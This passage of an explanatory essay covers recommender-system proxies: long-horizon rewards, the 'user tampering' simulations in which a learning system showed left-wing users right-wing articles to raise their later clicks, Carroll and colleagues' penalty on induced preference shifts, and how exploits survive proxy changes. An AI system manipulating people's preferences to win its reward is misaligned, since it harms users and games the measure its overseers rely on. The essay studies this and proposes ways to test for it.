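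This differs from ranking by return visits directly, which would also reward content that pulls people back on impulse. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a platform could maximize daily users by promoting such content.

The method assumes that impulsive pull fades faster than the pull of lasting value. When Agarwal and colleagues made the two fade equally fast, their estimates of what each self wanted became very inaccurate. They also leave out long-term addiction, in which people keep returning whatever their experience. Allcott and colleagues' evidence of habit in social media use is a serious problem for this assumption, because the method would count a lasting habit as lasting value, and ranking by the result could strengthen the habit.

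The evidence so far comes from synthetic data generated by the same model, so it shows that the method works if the model is right. The method also needs a lot of data. One simulation used about a million sessions for a single user, which would take someone who opens an app ten times a day 280 years. A platform would have to pool data from people with similar tastes, as Agarwal and colleagues suggest. Their proof also assumes that what a user sees doesn't depend on when they visited before, but real feeds learn from every visit.

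### Systems that gain by changing what users want

Rewarding later behavior gives a ranking system credit for effects that immediate clicks miss, but also for any change in the user that makes later clicks easier to win. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) call this "user tampering" in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. They define it as a system learning to recommend something it would not have recommended if recommendations had no effect on people's preferences.

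Kasirzadeh and Evans tested the idea on five simulated users, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. The system made 30 recommendations to each user, each time picking a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the others. The researchers also built in a polarizing effect, so that seeing articles from the opposing side made users more likely to click on articles from their own.

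The system learned to exploit this with four of the five users, all except the centrist. With the left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what they liked. It then showed them mainly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, before switching to left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often.

Whether the tactic increases total clicks depends on how far ahead the system counts them. As an invented example, suppose that seeing seven right-wing articles raises the strongly left-wing user's chance of clicking on left-wing ones from 40% to 75%.

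| Recommendations that count | Clicks from left-wing articles only | Clicks from seven right-wing articles, then left-wing ones |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 13 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 30 | 12.0 | 18.0 |

A system that counts only the next click gains nothing by showing the right-wing articles. With these numbers, it gains only if it counts clicks over more than 13 recommendations.

The simulation can't show that feeds polarize people, because Kasirzadeh and Evans built that effect into it, in a form they call greatly simplified. They also chose a learning method that is guaranteed to find the best strategy eventually. The result therefore shows that tampering was the best strategy in this small simulation, not that a commercial system learning from noisy data would discover it.

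Carroll and colleagues tested a remedy, also on simulated users, in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They penalized a system for shifting users' preferences, then scored its recommendations against three versions of what each user wanted.

| Preferences used to judge the recommendations | Score without penalty | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|
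| Those the user ended up with | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those the user started with | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those the user would have had after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The system scored higher without the penalty when judged by the preferences it had produced in users, which are the ones a platform would see in its engagement data. But its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by the preferences users started with. The penalty also worked when the system trained on an estimated model of its users, as a real platform would have to. In that case, it raised the score based on initial preferences from −1.24 to 5.61.

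Deciding which changes in users' tastes to penalize is hard, because people develop new interests on their own and also use feeds to find them. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that a system tied to a user's old tastes would keep withholding political news from someone who had since become interested in politics. A random feed isn't a neutral standard either, because it also influences people.

### How far the simulations apply to real feeds

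One could reasonably reply to these results that deployed systems optimize over periods too short to manipulate anyone. Pinterest's reward for later actions stops at the end of the session, and Meta tested its question about coming back by comparing answers with next-day returns. Political opinions seldom change that quickly. Field experiments on short-term exposure to one-sided recommendations have also found limited effects on polarization.

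This is a good reason to doubt that today's feeds plan political conversions, but the protection is weaker than it sounds. Someone watching short videos may see more than 13 recommendations in a few minutes, and a taste for a new kind of video can presumably form faster than a political opinion. As the work on long-term surrogates shows, platforms are also trying to optimize over longer horizons, which reward the system more for slower changes in users.

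A platform may also select for such changes without any system planning them. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe earlier work by Krueger and colleagues on population-based training, in which engineers train many versions of a system and keep the best performers. A version can perform well because it changes its users, or because it attracts users who are easier to please. Launching whichever ranking wins a long A/B test selects versions in a similar way. If one version makes people fonder of cliffhangers and they come back more often, it will win, even if each recommendation is chosen only to get the next click.

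The experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues provides field evidence for one step in this argument. Accounts that people had found through the algorithm kept shaping what they saw after it was turned off. The experiment doesn't show that X's system benefited from this effect or had learned to produce it.

To test for tampering directly, a platform would need to rank one group of users' feeds with a normally trained system and another group's with a system trained as if recommendations couldn't change people. After some months, it would give both groups the same feed, as Google did with its ads, and compare what they clicked on and what they said they wanted. If the normally trained system had made people easier to engage but no more satisfied, that would be evidence of tampering in a real feed.

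### Three outcomes of replacing a proxy

A new proxy removes an exploit when the harm the exploit does to users lowers an item's score by more than the exploit otherwise raises it. Watch time made the crudest misleading thumbnails ineffective because people who felt tricked left at once. A misleading title can still raise total watch time if it attracts enough extra clicks to make up for the viewers who leave early. The harm also has to appear before the platform stops measuring, or it won't affect the score.

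An exploit persists under a new proxy when creators can change it so that the proxy doesn't measure the harm. Under watch time, creators could move the curiosity gap from the headline to the ending, where an immediate survey can miss it too. Some exploits harm other people, such as the target of a cruel joke, and a survey of satisfied viewers won't detect that harm, however long after viewing it is given.

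A new proxy creates a new incentive when it rewards something that the old one ignored and that creators can produce more easily than value. Ranking by watch time gave creators a reason to pad tutorials, which ranking by clicks had not. It gave them little reason to start arguments, but Facebook did when it made a long comment count as much as 30 likes. Long-horizon rewards may similarly create an incentive to change people's tastes.

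YouTube's switch to watch time had all three effects at once, so there is no single answer to whether it removed exploits. A subtler exploit can also be more or less harmful than the one it replaces. A padded tutorial wastes a few minutes but still answers the question for those who wait, which is better than a thumbnail for a video that doesn't exist. A false cure that viewers rate highly may do far more harm than either. To find out whether a new proxy has removed an exploit or replaced it with another, a platform has to check the new ranking against a later measure that it doesn't rank by, such as whether viewers are still glad a month afterwards that they watched. If the proxy improves and that measure doesn't, the exploit has probably been replaced.
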